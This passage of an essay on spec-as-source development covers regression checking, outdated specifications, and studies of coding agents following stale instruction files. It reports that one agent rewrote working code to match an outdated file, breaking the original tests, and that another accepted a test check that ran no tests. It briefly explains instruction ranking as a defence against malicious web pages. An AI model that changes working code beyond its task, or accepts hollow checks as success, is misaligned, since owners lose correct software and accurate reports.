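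The last step finds unwanted changes. Of the 43,200 minutes in the 30 days before a booking, the edit should change the result for 1,440 and leave it unchanged for the other 41,760. A computer can compare the two refund functions on all of these in moments, but only if the owner has kept the old code, which is the best record of what the site used to do. The old program may contain bugs, though, so a person still has to judge each unexpected difference.

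The new sentence also leaves open which rule applies to customers who booked when the site promised refunds up to 24 hours ahead. If the specification describes only the current rule, the regenerated site will probably apply the 48-hour limit to them too. Somebody has to decide whether the old promise still holds and add that decision to the specification.

In October 2026, the Java developer Eisele (2026) described a real example of the first problem in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* While working on a shopping-cart policy with IBM's coding assistant Bob, he changed a limit in the design from 30 to 90 days, but the code still used 30. Every old test passed, and every requirement's identifier was still connected. He explains that "the new decision hadn't reached the assertions."

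One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows a weakness in a common safeguard. Many teams link each requirement to its tests by an identifier, and a tool can check that no link is missing. That check doesn't show whether a test still matches its requirement. A stricter tool could mark a test as unreviewed whenever someone edits its requirement, which would at least have drawn attention to the cart test.

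Formal specifications can also fall behind the code. In another of Eisele's experiments, a TLA+ model checker found a sequence of steps that let two callers reserve the last item in stock, and a separate proof in Lean checked the arithmetic. Neither check showed that the Java code matched the formal version, so he still needed tests and a review of the connection between the two.

### Agents that follow outdated text

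Agents often work with outdated text. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects to test what happens when an instruction file contradicts a convention used throughout the existing code. For example, the file might specify the print command for status messages, while the code used a logging system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

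The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, except on money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

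Xu and Wu think this happens because of how the two sources reach the model. The agent software delivers the file as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The same training would lead a model to follow an outdated line in the file over the code.

They then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The agents now followed the code in 91.4 percent of choices, reported the conflicts they found in every run and passed all the tests.

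The sentence works because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. But a team that has just adopted a new convention also has a file that disagrees with its code, and it wants the agent to follow the file. Giving precedence to the code would be wrong under spec-as-source, because when the owner changes the refund limit to 48 hours, the agent would keep the 24 it sees in the code. The request to report every disagreement is the more useful half of the sentence because it lets a person decide.

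Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three instructions that had gone out of date in public repositories. One, from the program pyflow, gave a command for running tests in a folder that the maintainers had since moved. The researchers had two models fix 22 bugs with each instruction left unchanged, corrected or removed, in 732 runs.

The agents ran pyflow's outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the agent's fix ran no tests. The agent had passed the output through another command to shorten it, and the system reported success. Sonnet 5.5 recovered, but it used about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, an increase of a third. The agents used an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. They never used an outdated code location, because their tasks didn't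 require it.

The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none repaired the instruction file, so the mistake would still be there in the next session. Removing the outdated test command didn't save Sonnet 5.5 any work, because the agent then had to find out how to run the tests.

The two studies suggest that outdated sentences are dangerous when following them causes no error. An agent eventually discovers that a folder is missing, because a command that uses it finds nothing. But it can follow a sentence with the old refund limit and break a correct site without noticing.

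### How much to regenerate

An owner who wants to change the refund limit can regenerate the whole site, regenerate only the part that calculates refunds, or have an agent edit the existing code and the specification together.

Regenerating all the code is the purest form of spec-as-source, but it also risks the most unwanted changes. Suppose customers rely on 500 behaviours that the specification doesn't settle, and each has a 1 percent chance of changing when a model rewrites the site. An average of five will then change with each rewrite. The site also has a database of bookings, which the new code won't be able to read if it expects a different format. So even this approach has to keep the database format fixed or convert the old data.

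If the refund calculation depends on only 20 of those behaviours, regenerating it alone changes one of them about one time in five. These figures are invented, but the ratio between them depends only on how much of the program the model rewrites. To regenerate the refund code alone, the owner needs the rest of the site to call it through an interface that doesn't change, such as a function that takes the booking's start, the time of cancellation and the price. The owner can then test the new version against the old one and swap them.

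*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) proposes maintaining a specification that would suit this approach, with five parts: requirements, contracts and invariants, interfaces and data formats, tests, and preferences such as speed. Some of these can stay in ordinary language. A generated program is correct if it satisfies all five, even if it differs from an earlier program. Any behaviour missing from all five parts may therefore change, which gives a model more freedom than some owners will want. The approach also stops working when the interface has to change. If the owner allows partial refunds for group bookings, every part of the site that requests a refund may need new code.

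Editing the code and specification together means no longer treating the code as disposable. The agent might change one number in the code, one in the specification and a few tests, which a reviewer can see on one screen. Unwanted changes are least likely here because the agent leaves most of the program alone. Piskala considers this spec-anchored approach the best choice for most production systems. It is also the most exposed to spec decay, because nothing stops the next person from changing only the code.

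Eisele, in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, would keep much less text. He argues that code is the fact, because customers depend on what the software does, and after three years they may rely even on a mistake. He recommends a short "change brief" describing how the next version's behaviour will differ from the current one. After the release, the team discards most of the brief and moves any lasting rule into a form that machines enforce, such as a test, a database constraint or an access policy. He would also keep brief notes on reasons that don't fit anywhere else.

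This avoids much of the decay, because developers are more likely to notice a failing test than an outdated paragraph. But Eisele's cart tests passed while checking the wrong limit, so moving a rule into a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will update it. The booking site's owner may also be unable to read a database constraint, and would lose the only version of the refund policy that a non-programmer can check.

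Commercial spec-as-source tools have mostly worked on a small scale. When Böckeler tried Tessl's framework in September 2025, it was in private beta. One command produced a specification from an existing JavaScript file, and another, `tessl build`, regenerated the file from it. Each specification had a section for the interface that other files used, and tags that seemed to tell Tessl what to generate and test. Tessl's team regarded the framework as more of a future product than the company's public registry. Andrey Breslav, who led the design of the Kotlin programming language, started CodeSpeak with the similar aim of letting people maintain specifications instead of code.

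Tessl's design is close to regenerating one module behind a fixed interface. Böckeler thought working on one file at a time probably reduced errors, because the model had fewer steps to interpret. She also worried the approach could combine the inflexibility of the old model-driven tools with the unpredictability of language models. With one specification per file, a site of 200 files has 200 specifications, and an owner who changes the refund limit has to find every specification that mentions it.
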